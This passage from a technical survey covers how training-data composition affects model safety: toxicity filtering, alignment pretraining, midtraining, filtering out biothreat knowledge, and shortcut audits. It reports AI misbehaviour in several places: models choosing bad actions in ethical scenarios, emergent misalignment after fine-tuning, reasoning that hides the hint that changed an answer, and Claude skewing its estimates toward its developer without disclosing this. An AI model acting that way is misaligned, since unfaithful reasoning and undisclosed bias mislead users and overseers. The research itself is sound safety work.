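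Later training removed part of the benefit of filtering. The researchers fine-tuned all the models on a small set of safe, attractive pictures. The unsafe rate of the cleanest model rose by 8.7 points, to 25.3%, while the rates of the other models trained on about 8 million pictures rose by 4.4 to 6.0 points. The gap between the cleanest and the most contaminated model shrank from 9.8 points to 6.9.

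These results are consistent with those of Li and colleagues, whose untreated models also became more toxic as the share of toxic data rose. Friedrich and colleagues measured the effect of filtering alone, and their later fine-tuning was meant to improve how the pictures looked. Li and colleagues measured which pretrained model responds best to a treatment aimed at toxicity. Neither experiment shows whether an image generator trained on unsafe pictures would be easier to steer away from producing them.

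### Adding text about AI systems

A language model also learns from articles and stories about AI, many of which describe systems that deceive people or seek power. When the model answers as an AI assistant, it may predict that the assistant would behave the same way. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* with models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens.

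The researchers gave some models artificial documents in which an AI system faces a high-stakes choice and behaves well, and gave others documents in which the AI behaves badly. They added the documents throughout training (about 1% of the data), only during the last 50 billion tokens, or in an extra billion tokens at the end. The last two methods used about a tenth as much added text as the first. For another model, they instead filtered out most text about AI.

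They then asked each model to choose between a good and a bad action in 2,671 scenarios. The table shows how often the models chose the bad one, before and after identical post-training.

| Change to the training text | When | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 44.7% | 34.9% |
| Most text about AI removed | Throughout | 30.9% | 30.8% |
| AI behaving well added | Throughout | 9.2% | 13.2% |
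| AI behaving well added | Last 50 billion tokens | 6.0% | 24.2% |
| AI behaving well added | Extra billion tokens | 0.9% | 15.2% |
| AI behaving badly added | Throughout | 50.8% | 26.9% |
| AI behaving badly added | Last 50 billion tokens | 67.2% | 44.6% |
| AI behaving badly added | Extra billion tokens | 73.5% | 45.7% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing text about AI, and most of the effect remained after post-training. The researchers had written the examples to match the test scenarios, so they also tested the models on 1,503 textbook-based questions for which they had written no examples. Adding good examples throughout training reduced bad choices on those questions from 39.6% to 5.9% before post-training, and from 29.2% to 9.6% after it.

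Adding bad examples throughout training had the most surprising result. It made the pretrained model slightly worse, but after post-training the model chose the bad action less often than one trained with no added text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure made the behaviour easier for post-training to target, as Li and colleagues found for toxicity. But adding bad examples late made the finished models worse. The researchers did only one training run per setting and couldn't clearly explain some of these patterns, so this is weak support for adding bad examples on purpose.

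The good examples also lowered average scores on seven ability tests by 2 to 4 points, and they did not protect models from emergent misalignment after narrow fine-tuning. Stories with kind AI characters had much less effect than documents about specific high-stakes choices. The evaluation had models choose between two written options, which is much simpler than acting over a long task.

### When post-training contradicts the added text

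The post-training in that experiment did not contradict the good examples. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of a few later examples that do. The experiments used models with up to 110 billion parameters and an invented task in which the model chooses a ship and crew for a trading voyage. The model can either follow a charter of rules or maximise profit.

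The researchers trained the largest model on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow the charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit led to the same choice. In new cases where the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. But when they replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured profit over the charter, the rate fell to 13%. In conversation, the model still endorsed the charter about as strongly as before, so a developer who only asked about its principles would have missed the change.

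The documents also did little to teach rules that fine-tuning never demonstrated. In another experiment, the fine-tuning examples covered five of the charter's seven rules. The largest model trained on the documents followed the other two rules 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model trained without them. For a model with 27 billion parameters, the rates were 37% and 26%. The gain was even smaller when the documents described those two rules without showing anyone apply them.

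Added text therefore seems to work best when post-training is consistent with it and demonstrates the most important behaviour. Adding text is a poor way to make up for errors in the post-training data.

### When to add safety text

In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) tested the effect of the last stretch of pretraining. They trained copies of a partly trained 1-billion-parameter model on another 500 million tokens, using a different kind of text for each copy. One kind, safety text, contained harmful requests, unsafe draft answers and critiques of those drafts. All copies then had the same post-training.

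After supervised fine-tuning, the safety-text model and a web-text model refused harmful requests about equally often. In the next stage, preference training for general helpfulness lowered the web-text model's refusal rate by 32.2 points and the safety-text model's by 24.0. When the researchers instead rewarded correct answers to arithmetic problems, the rates fell by 16.9 and 6.1 points, respectively. Tests run before this last stage would not have shown the difference between the models.

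The order of the text mattered as well as its content. Lu and colleagues trained two more copies of the model on the same safety text and web text, but in opposite orders. Averaged over three tests, the refusal rate fell by 21 points in the copy trained on the safety text last and by 36 points in the copy trained on it first.

The protection was 9.1 points when the final stretch was about 1% as long as the training before it, 3.0 points at 0.1%, and 0.5 points at 0.0125%. If the same proportions hold for larger models, a model pretrained on 4 trillion tokens would need about 40 billion tokens of safety text to get the 9.1-point protection. The safety-text model also refused more harmless requests, and a separate classifier found at most a weak difference in how harmful the two models' answers were, so the safety text mainly preserved a general tendency to refuse.

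Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens and varied when the safety interventions began. They added example refusals, along with harmful passages rewritten to explain the risks, from the start, after 20% of training, after 60%, or never. Before these additions, a model saw only safe text. In some versions, they also put a special marker in harmful passages.

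The best starting point depended on how the model generated its answers. With ordinary generation, starting after 20% or 60% gave the safest pretrained models, and the model that saw only safe text was the least safe. With a method that discards possible continuations the model is likely to mark as harmful, starting at the beginning was usually best, although a later start gave more protection against prompts optimised to break the model's safeguards.

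An earlier start also made it easier for a probe to distinguish safe from harmful text, especially with the markers. This fits the idea that exposure helps a model recognise harmful content. But an earlier start means more safety text in total, so the experiment doesn't completely separate the effect of timing from the effect of amount. More safety text did not consistently make the models safer, which suggests that timing has some effect of its own.

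No matter when Sam and colleagues introduced safety text, they kept including it until the end of pretraining. Together with the reversed-order test, this gives developers good reason to include safety text in the final part of pretraining, though the best time to start is less certain.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out

Some content, such as instructions for making a biological weapon, is dangerous because a model could help someone act on it. Post-training can teach a model to refuse to give that help, but the knowledge stays in the weights. Anyone who can download the weights can remove the refusals with more fine-tuning.

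*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested filters that remove text about biological threats before pretraining. Models with 6.9 billion parameters, trained on the filtered data, resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of fine-tuning meant to teach them the missing knowledge. They resisted more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with safeguards added after pretraining. The filtering took less than 1% of the total training computation.

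It is difficult to remove dangerous knowledge without also removing useful knowledge close to it. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove medical knowledge, as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge, while preserving knowledge of biology. They compared removing whole documents with removing only the medical tokens within them. For the same loss of medical ability, removing tokens reduced ability in biology less.

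The effect also grew with the size of the model. At 1.8 billion parameters, training on unfiltered text would need only about 1/7,000 of the computation to predict medical text as well as the token-filtered model did, and about 1/30 to match the document-filtered model. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams. Fine-tuning took 13 times as much text to restore medical ability after token filtering as after a leading method for making a trained model forget a subject.

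Rathi and Radford found that filtering medical content out of training data does not necessarily make a model worse at recognising medical questions, whereas a model trained on little toxic text is worse at recognising toxicity. After training to refuse medical questions, the token-filtered model refused new ones about twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary questions. The document-filtered model learned the distinction badly, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

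One proposed explanation is that the token-filtered model can recognise medical text simply because the words are unfamiliar. Toxic sentences often consist of ordinary words, so recognising them depends on having seen those words used in a toxic way. But recognition based on unfamiliarity is crude. Probes on the filtered models had trouble distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, so a developer probably couldn't teach such a model to discuss one and refuse the other.

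Filtering training data also gives little protection when someone supplies the missing information. *Deep Ignorance* found that models trained on filtered data could still use harmful information given in the prompt. A model that can search the web might therefore need other safeguards.

### Choosing for a particular model

Whether to include or filter out a kind of content depends partly on whether the model needs to recognise it. A chatbot that has to handle insults politely needs to recognise them, so removing every example may make the chatbot harder to train. Filtering suits knowledge that the model doesn't need for its legitimate work, provided that a filter can separate it from knowledge the model does need.

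The choice depends partly on who will control the model after release. A company that runs a model on its own servers can apply steering to every answer. If it publishes the weights, users can leave the steering out, and the model trained with 10% toxic data is then more toxic than the one trained on clean data. Filtering is more attractive for published weights because users can't simply switch it off.

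Whether to add toxic data depends on the post-training that will follow. Extra toxic data is worth testing if the developer plans steering or preference training against toxicity, but it brought little benefit with supervised fine-tuning. If no later stage will address toxicity, filtering is safer. Good examples are also worth adding, preferably up to the end of pretraining, but the developer should check the fine-tuning data for even a few examples that contradict them.

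A developer who is still unsure can train small models with different shares of the content, such as 0%, 5%, 10% and 15%, and compare them after the full planned post-training. In the toxicity experiment, comparing only the pretrained models would have made clean data look better, even though the 10% model was less toxic after every treatment in the table.

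## Testing a trained model for the effects of a skew

Tests for a skew range from counting labels in a spreadsheet to retraining the model many times. The table lists them roughly in order of the resources they require.

| Test | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Count labels against recorded attributes | Which attributes predict the label | Whether a model can detect or use them |
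| Train on inputs with the relevant part removed | That the rest of the input gives the label away | Whether the full model relies on the rest |
| Score each group separately | Which groups the model handles badly | Why |
| Change one feature and compare answers | That answers depend on the feature | Dependence on features nobody thought to change |
| Train a probe on the activations | That the model encodes the feature | That answers depend on it |
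| Remove the feature from the activations | That answers depend on what the tester removed | That the tester removed nothing else |
| Retrain without the suspected examples | That those examples caused the behaviour | What it is about them that matters |

### Auditing the data

The first test compares how often each label occurs with each recorded attribute. In Waterbirds, the odds that a bird is a waterbird are 1,057 to 184 on water and 56 to 3,498 on land, which gives an odds ratio of

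$$\frac{1{,}057/184}{56/3{,}498} \approx 359$$

An odds ratio of 1 would mean no association.

The second test can detect cues that nobody recorded. A tester covers the bird in every picture and trains a small network to predict the label from the rest. Accuracy well above the 77% that comes from always answering "landbird" would mean the rest of the picture contains cues to the label. The cover should have the same shape and position in every picture, because a bird-shaped cover would still show the bird's outline.

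The same test works on text. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Singh (2026) notes in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement* that models given only the second sentence can exploit shortcuts in these datasets. The real task requires both sentences, so any success above guessing comes from how people wrote the sentences.

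Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration built a tool called G-AUDIT for checking medical datasets before training. Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, describe the two scores it gives each recorded attribute. Utility is the information that the attribute $A$ provides about the label $Y$:

$$\text{utility} = H(Y) - H(Y \mid A)$$

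Here $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the label, and $H(Y \mid A)$ is the uncertainty that remains after the attribute is known. The tool adjusts the result for chance and rescales it so that an attribute scores 1 if it fully determines the label. The background in Waterbirds would score about 0.7. Detectability measures how well a network can recover the attribute from the input. An attribute is a likely shortcut if both scores are high.

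If a disease affects how a scan looks, a network might predict the attribute by first detecting the disease. To prevent this when measuring detectability, G-AUDIT trains a separate attribute network for each label. It doesn't do so when the inputs cause the outcome, as when a patient's condition determines survival, because separating the data by label would then create false links. For example, among patients who died, those without wounds are more likely to have had a serious disease, even if wounds and disease are unrelated among patients in general.

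Drenkow and colleagues applied the tool to 25,331 pictures of skin lesions, labelled malignant or benign.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The researchers had resized and cropped all the pictures to the same dimensions, so the networks probably recognised traces of the camera or clinic. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* (August 2026) describes how this can happen in a dataset that combined pictures from a cancer clinic and a general dermatology clinic. The two clinics used different cameras, and the cancer clinic's pictures often included a ruler for measuring growths.

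In a balanced dataset, a marker with a utility of 0.05 matches the label about 63% of the time. To find out how much harm such a marker could do, Drenkow and colleagues added an artificial mark to the pictures and varied how often it matched the label. They then tested the trained networks on pictures where the mark always indicated the wrong answer. When the mark's utility equaled that of the three riskiest attributes, the AUC fell by about 0.2. This is roughly the worst case, because the mark was perfectly detectable and always misleading in the test.

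An earlier version of the tool, *Data AUDIT* (2023), also used inserted marks. Across hundreds of trained models, it reliably identified marks that caused bias, even ones people could hardly see.

G-AUDIT also works on text and tables. Drenkow and colleagues used it on 5,201 passages from medical records, which annotators had labelled for stigmatising language. In two of the three labelling tasks, the clinical specialty predicted the label better than the patient's race or sex did. A model that uses specialty could still treat groups differently, since all the obstetrics patients were women and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black. In 34,386 intensive-care records, many of the most detectable attributes were missing values (such as an unrecorded temperature), which can reflect how a hospital orders its tests.

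The scores can't show whether a predictive attribute is legitimate. Age, for example, may be a real risk factor for skin cancer, so someone who knows the subject has to judge each result. The tool also covers only recorded attributes.

### Scoring each group

Scoring a model separately on each group can reveal a problem that an average hides. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) trained BERT, a language model often used for classification, to recognise toxic online comments. Its average accuracy was 92.6%, but its accuracy was 59.0% on the lowest-scoring of 16 groups, each defined by a label and a mentioned identity (for example, non-toxic comments that mention a particular religion).

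The rarest groups often have too few examples for a reliable score. If a model gets a share $p$ of $n$ independent test examples right, the 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For an accuracy of 60% on 56 examples, this gives a margin of 12.8 points, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 73%. The table shows how many examples a narrower margin requires. The last column assumes that the tester collects pictures at random from a source with the same proportions as the Waterbirds training set, where 1.2% of pictures show waterbirds on land.

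| Margin at 60% accuracy | Examples of the group | Random pictures needed |
|---|---|---|
| 13 points | 56 | 4,795 |
| 5 points | 369 | about 31,600 |
| 3 points | 1,025 | about 87,800 |

Deliberately collecting more examples of the rare group takes much less work than enlarging the whole test set. Even standard benchmarks can have too few examples of rare groups. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues, 2026) used a CelebA test set with 9,767 women who aren't blond but only 180 blond men, so an accuracy of 43% on blond men has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points.

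Small groups also make model comparisons unreliable. If two models score 60% and 70% on separate samples of 56, the margin of error on the difference is nearly 18 points. Testing both on the same pictures helps, because the tester can count only the pictures that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. Suppose only the second model is right on 8 pictures and only the first is right on 2. If the models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 11% of the time.

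Measured worst-group accuracy also tends to be too low, because it is the lowest of several noisy scores. If a model's true accuracy is 80% on every group and each group has 56 test examples, the lowest of four scores will average about 74%, and the lowest of 16 about 71%. A developer who identifies the worst group on one sample should measure that group's accuracy again on a second sample.

A permutation test shows whether chance could explain a gap between groups. The tester randomly reassigns the group labels many times and counts how often a gap at least as large appears. In a simulated clinical audit, *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation* found a gap of 0.256 for a logistic regression and 0.055 for a random forest, a more complex model. Chance would produce a gap at least that large less than 1% of the time for the logistic regression and 57% of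 the time for the random forest. The audit therefore found clear evidence of bias only in the simpler, more interpretable model.

For a fine-tuned language model, the groups can be kinds of behaviour. Domingues and colleagues point out that a single rate of misaligned answers doesn't show which behaviours changed. They count a change as emergent misalignment only if both the question and the harmful content of the answer are outside the subject of the fine-tuning, and the change isn't just a loss of ability. They would not count an increase in bad medical advice from a model trained on bad medical advice.

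### Changing one feature

Groups can differ in more than the suspected feature, so a low score doesn't identify the cause. A more direct test changes one feature of an input and keeps everything else the same. Li and Xu (2021), in *Discover the Unknown Biased Attribute of an Image Classifier*, write the condition that an unbiased classifier should meet as

$$P(\hat{t} \mid I(s = s_1)) = P(\hat{t} \mid I(s = s_2))$$

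where $I(s = s_1)$ and $I(s = s_2)$ are two versions of a picture that differ only in attribute $s$, and $\hat{t}$ is the predicted label. A classifier that judges whether a face is smiling, for example, should give the same answer when an editor makes the person look older.

This test also reduces the sample-size problem. A tester with few pictures of waterbirds on land can take the more common pictures of waterbirds on water and replace the background. The original and edited pictures show the same bird, so a change in the answer can't come from one bird being harder to recognise than another.

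The edits must be realistic and leave the correct answer unchanged. If the edited pictures have visible seams around the bird, the model may be reacting to the seams. Replacing one land background with another is a useful control, because it adds the same kind of seam without changing the suspected feature.

According to The Jerusalem Post, one skin-lesion model learned to associate clinicians' skin markings with malignant lesions and produced 40% more false positives when markings were visible. *CausalFlip* (Wang, Zhu and Li, 2026) uses pairs of questions with similar wording but different correct answers. In one pair, the first question asks whether higher umbrella sales cause traffic jams during the monsoon, and the second asks whether the monsoon causes both. Each pair is split between the training and test sets, so a model that matches wording will tend to repeat the training answer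 and get the test question wrong.

### Finding text shortcuts without group labels

Ravuru and Srivastava automated the search for features to change. A language model reads training examples without labels and suggests surface patterns, each written as a short piece of code that returns true or false. One pattern might check whether the second sentence contains "never". The method runs the code on the data, compares the results with the labels, and keeps patterns that are strongly associated with a label, provided the association also appears in a separate part of the data.

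The next step tests whether the trained model uses each pattern. A language model edits it out of a sample of texts without changing the correct answer. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and another language model checks the meaning. The effect is the average of

$$\Delta p = p(y \mid x_{\text{edited}}) - p(y \mid x)$$

where $y$ is the label associated with the pattern. The method counts the pattern as a shortcut if removing it clearly lowers this probability, by at least 3 percentage points on average.

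On natural language inference, the search found ten patterns, including known shortcuts such as negation and words shared by the two sentences. BERT used nine of the ten, and RoBERTa, a similar model with more extensive pretraining, used six. Neither model used the pattern of "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, although its odds ratio was 10. A strong association in the data therefore doesn't prove that a model relies on it.

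Film reviews provided a negative control, because words such as "brilliant" predict a positive label by expressing the opinion that the model has to recognise. The search found ten such patterns in each of two collections of reviews. Thirteen of the 20 were common enough to test, and the method classified none of those 13 as a shortcut.

On the toxic comments, the method recovered six of the eight identity groups that annotators had labelled but missed "male" and "female". Even so, retraining the model's final layer with the discovered groups raised BERT's worst-group accuracy to 71.8%, compared with 70.1% in earlier work that used hand-labelled groups.

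The method can find only shortcuts that a short piece of code can express, so it misses those based on topic or writing style. It often removes several patterns in one edit, so the measured effect may be larger than that of any single pattern. People checked 100 accepted edits and found that 94 had kept the correct answer.

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the search, without the editing step, on a collection of preferred and rejected chatbot answers. In the safety section, an apologetic refusal predicted the label with an odds ratio of 161. In the section on following precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate patterns passed the statistical tests. That section may have no surface shortcuts, or it may have some that the code couldn't express.

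### Heat maps and probes

A tester can also find an unknown shortcut by examining which parts of an input affect the answer. For an image classifier, software can produce a heat map that estimates how much each pixel contributed to the answer. Thousands of maps are too many to inspect one by one, so the tester shrinks them to the same size, clusters similar ones and examines a few from each cluster. For example, a cluster of X-ray maps that are brightest at the metal token would suggest that the network is identifying the hospital. ExMap, a method from 2024, uses heat maps to find unlabelled groups in the data.

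Heat maps show where a cue is but not what it is. If the map is brightest on the bird, the network could be using the bird's shape or a colour that happens to be common in the training data. The maps are also little help with a shortcut spread over the whole picture, such as traces of image compression. A suspicious cluster is a reason to edit the feature and compare the model's answers before and after.

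A probe can test for a particular feature that a heat map can't isolate, but a successful probe doesn't prove that the model uses the feature. Suppose a network stores evidence about the bird in one activation, $h_1$, and evidence about the background in another, $h_2$, and computes its answer from

$$\text{score} = 2h_1 + c\,h_2$$

where a positive score means "waterbird". A probe can read the background from $h_2$ equally well whatever the value of $c$. If $c$ is 0, the background has no effect on the answer. If $c$ is 1.5, a waterbird on land with $h_1 = 1$ and $h_2 = -2$ scores $-1$, which is wrong. Setting $h_2$ to zero raises the score to 2 and corrects the answer. The probe gives the same result for both networks, and only the intervention distinguishes them.

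Real networks also encode many features that are of little use for their task. Drenkow and colleagues probed trained skin-lesion classifiers for the patient's sex and got an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms) of 0.77. Yet sex provided almost no information about malignancy in that dataset. Networks usually start from general pretraining, which teaches them to recognise many things the later task doesn't need.

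Singh tried to identify harmful encoding by comparing two probes, one for the correct label and one for the shortcut. If their directions are $w_c$ and $w_s$, the overlap is

$$\left|\cos(w_c, w_s)\right|$$

An overlap near 1 means the model represents the shortcut and the label in almost the same direction, and an overlap near 0 means the directions are separate.

Singh fine-tuned two small language models, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, to classify film reviews. In one version of the data, 99% of the reviews had a formatting cue: negative reviews were in capital letters and positive ones in lower case. After this training, Llama's accuracy on reviews without the cue was 49.0%, compared with 93.2% after training without the cue. In another version, the cue was a speaker number at the start of the review. Probes could detect this cue easily, but in runs with more training data its overlap with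 the label was below 0.01 in both models, compared with 0.28 and 0.23 for capital letters.

Singh concludes that overlap shows when a shortcut is likely to be harmful. Overlap did indicate which cue was more harmful, but a low overlap doesn't show that a model is safe. Overlap was low with the speaker cue, yet Llama scored 30 points lower on reviews without the cue than on reviews with it. Each setting had only one run.

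Detectors can also raise false alarms. *ShortKit-ML* compared 12 ways of detecting shortcuts in the activations of medical-image models. Three of them reported a bias in artificial data that had none. Requiring at least seven to agree removed the false alarms but would have missed a weak bias that only five detected. On real chest X-rays, a projection of one model's activations almost completely separated men from women. Sex is therefore easy to read from the activations, but this doesn't show that the model uses it for diagnosis.

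### Removing features from the activations

Vitry and colleagues developed a way to find and remove image shortcuts without group labels or retraining. The method cuts small patches from pictures that the classifier assigned to a class, then breaks the patches' activations down into about ten directions, called concepts. One concept might respond to feathers and another to waves.

The next step uses the classifier's mistakes on held-out pictures. When the classifier misses a waterbird, the bird's own features are usually present and the water background is missing. When it mistakes a landbird for a waterbird, the water background is often present. For each mistake, the method slightly changes the activations $a$ in the direction that most quickly reduces the loss $L$:

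$$a' = a - d\,\nabla_a L$$

where $d$ is the step size. It then records which concepts the change switches on or off. A concept's bias score is

$$S = \tfrac12\left(E_{\text{missed}} + E_{\text{false}}\right)$$

where $E_{\text{missed}}$ is the net share of missed members in which the correction switches the concept on, and $E_{\text{false}}$ is the net share of false members in which it switches the concept off. The researchers removed every concept with a score above 0.55 and, as a control, the same number of randomly chosen concepts.

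| | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, original model | 82.1% | 45.9% |
| Waterbirds, suspected concepts removed | 86.4% | 63.8% |
| Waterbirds, random concepts removed | 84.8% | 43.7% |
| CelebA, original model | 95.3% | 43.4% |
| CelebA, suspected concepts removed | 94.9% | 53.8% |
| CelebA, random concepts removed | 94.1% | 45.4% |

The Waterbirds result is good evidence that the answers depended on the removed concepts. Removing random concepts also raised average accuracy, but not accuracy on the worst group. The CelebA result is less certain because the effect of removing random concepts varied widely between runs.

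The method also failed to isolate gender in CelebA. The removed concepts correlated only weakly with gender and seemed to represent hair shape and length. A small patch can show long hair, but many features across the face indicate gender. Removing the concepts from a classifier of coloured digits gave mixed results. The method needs enough mistakes to analyse, so it is least informative for a model that rarely fails on the available data.

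If removing the suspected feature doesn't change the model's answers, the model may still be using it. The network may store the same information in several directions or layers, so removing one copy may leave another in use. If the answers do change, the cause may be damage to a useful feature that shares a direction with the suspected one, which is why a random control matters.

### Tracing behaviour to training examples

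Once a test has found an unwanted behaviour, training-data attribution can estimate which examples caused it. The exact way to measure an example's effect is to train the model again without it, which is too expensive to repeat for thousands of examples. Attribution methods instead estimate how the behaviour $\phi$ would change if the example counted slightly more in training:

$$\text{influence} = -\nabla_\theta \phi^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \ell$$

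Here $\nabla_\theta \ell$ is the gradient of the example's loss, which shows how training on the example changes the weights, and $\nabla_\theta \phi$ shows which changes to the weights would strengthen the behaviour. The matrix $H$ accounts for how much each change would raise the loss on the whole training set. The influence is high when training on the example changes the weights in a way that strengthens the behaviour. An example can therefore have a large effect on the model but little influence on the behaviour.

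Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, used attribution to study emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open-weight language model, on 5,900 examples of bad advice about cars, careers or education. They then collected ten answers to each of 44 test questions and had another language model score the answers for alignment. For the attribution, they compared better and worse answers to the same question, so general features such as grammar largely cancelled out.

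For the decisive check, the researchers trained 12 models on each choice of examples, varying the starting weights and data order. Training on one selected 5% of the bad advice, about 300 examples, produced up to 60% misaligned answers, while another 5% produced only 20%. The table shows the results of removing a fifth of the career advice instead.

| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
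| None | about 45% |
| Random 20% | about 45% |
| Most influential 20% | about 40% |
| Least influential 20% | almost 55% |
| Least harmful 20%, according to a safety classifier | about 47% |

Removing the 20% of training examples that the safety classifier, WildGuard, rated most harmful did not significantly change the rate. In another test, where half of the training examples were good advice, WildGuard separated good advice from bad almost perfectly (AUC 0.9998, compared with 0.917 for attribution). Filtering by attribution was still at least as effective. Identifying harmful examples is therefore different from identifying the ones that will change the model most.

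To check whether influence mattered beyond the extremes, the researchers ranked the examples by estimated influence and trained models on successive tenths of the list. Misalignment generally fell as estimated influence fell, from about 20 points above the level for a random selection to 20 points below it.

Training on only the least influential fifth of the examples still produced a misaligned model. That model also learned the bad advice itself less well, giving bad answers on the training subject just under 80% of the time, compared with about 95% for the model trained on the full set. Part of the difference in misalignment therefore probably comes from how strongly each model learned the task.

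The ranking of examples by influence depended on the model. Influence scores from different training runs of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Between models, the correlations were mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for car advice and sometimes negative for career and education advice. Filtering OLMo's data with another model's scores was generally less effective than filtering it with OLMo's own. The most influential examples tended to be overconfident and clearly wrong, but selecting examples by these qualities had a smaller effect than selecting them by influence.

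Anyone repeating this check should also remove random sets of the same size, because any removal can change the result. Comparing removal with a deliberate change to the suspected pattern is also useful. *Systematic auditing is essential to debiasing machine learning in biology* recommends this for models that predict whether two proteins interact. The audit first tests a model on an independent dataset, then modifies the training data to confirm or reject each suspected bias.

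Attribution takes much more compute than screening examples before training. Persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to particular traits, can also flag suspicious data. But *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

### How tests can mislead

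Developers often set aside part of a dataset for validation, which gives the validation data the same skew as the training data. With the Waterbirds training proportions, a model that uses only the background would score higher on such data than one that recognises the bird itself with 93% accuracy. Collecting more validation pictures from the same source would only make the developer more confident in the wrong model. The developer needs pictures from another source, or a set that deliberately breaks the suspected pairing between bird and background.

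Unknown attributes are harder to test for. A tester could check every combination of recorded features, but ten yes-or-no features and two labels make 2,048 groups. A test set of 10,000 examples would average about five per group, so some groups would score badly by chance. The important feature may also be missing from the records.

Li and Xu search for such features with an image generator. They look for a direction in the generator's internal space along which the classifier's answer changes most, and penalise directions that change the correct label or a feature they already know biases the classifier. A person then looks at a series of generated pictures and identifies the feature that is changing, such as age. Nobody has to guess the feature in advance, but the method can find only features that the generator can vary and a person can recognise.

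A language model can also behave well on standard questions because they don't resemble its training data. As the mixtures of insecure code and ordinary conversation showed, misalignment may appear only when a prompt looks like the training examples. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of April 2026* (2026) reports the same result after later fine-tuning on helpful and harmless conversations. The test should therefore include prompts that imitate the format and setting of the fine-tuning data.

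Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but reading it is an unreliable way to find out which cues they used, because it often omits the cue that changed the answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added hints to multiple-choice questions and examined cases in which a model switched to the hinted answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Newer models may have different rates.

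Reasoning steps can also follow a misleading pattern. Wang and colleagues found that the wording of a question could still mislead models trained to write out causal reasoning. Adding irrelevant text before the reasoning reduced these models' accuracy more than that of models trained to reason without writing out the steps.

Researchers can test whether a suspected cue affects a model's answers by comparing answers with and without it, rather than relying on the model's explanation. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, the AI safety researcher Owain Evans describes asking Claude for the probability that the AI investment bubble would burst. Claude gave lower estimates when the user mentioned possibly investing in Anthropic, its developer, but not when the user mentioned Google or OpenAI. Claude didn't mention this influence in its answers, and the researchers could see it only by changing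 the company's name.

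## Correcting a classifier that has learned a shortcut

A developer can usually reduce a classifier's reliance on a shortcut by giving more influence to the examples in which the shortcut fails. How to do that depends on what the developer knows about the data. Some datasets have a group label for every training image, which in Waterbirds identifies both the kind of bird and the background. Others have group labels for only a small set of images, or for none.

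### Group labels for every training image

Reweighting multiplies each example's loss by a weight so that every group counts equally. With $n$ examples in $m$ groups, an example from a group of size $n_g$ gets the weight

$$w_g = \frac{n}{m\,n_g}$$

| Waterbirds group | Images | Weight of each image |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 0.34 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 6.5 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 21.4 |
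| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 1.1 |

One waterbird on land now counts as much as 62 landbirds on land, and predicting the type of bird from the background is right for only half of the weighted data.

Reweighting can fail because a large network can memorise 56 images, bringing the loss on them close to zero. Multiplying that loss by a weight of 21.4 still gives almost nothing, so the weights then hardly affect training. In their 2020 study of large models, Sagawa and colleagues found that reweighting failed for this kind of network, while discarding examples from the common groups worked.

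Discarding examples until all groups are the same size would leave only 224 of the 4,795 Waterbirds images, but it has an advantage over reweighting. A network that fits every training example tends to place its boundary according to the most extreme ones, and the extremes of a large group usually lie farther from its centre. Suppose two groups follow bell curves whose centres are six standard deviations apart. On average, the most extreme of 3,498 examples lies about 3.6 standard deviations from its group's centre, and the most extreme of 56 lies about 2.3. A boundary halfway between these two examples is closer to the small group's centre, so the small group's error rate on new data is about 70 times the large group's. Making the groups equal in size moves the boundary back to the middle. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) tested the idea on the few most important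 features of networks trained on Waterbirds and CelebA, and discarding data improved accuracy on the worst group.

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) found in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* that both kinds of balancing did about as well as the best specialized methods of the time. They also trained faster and had no extra settings to tune.

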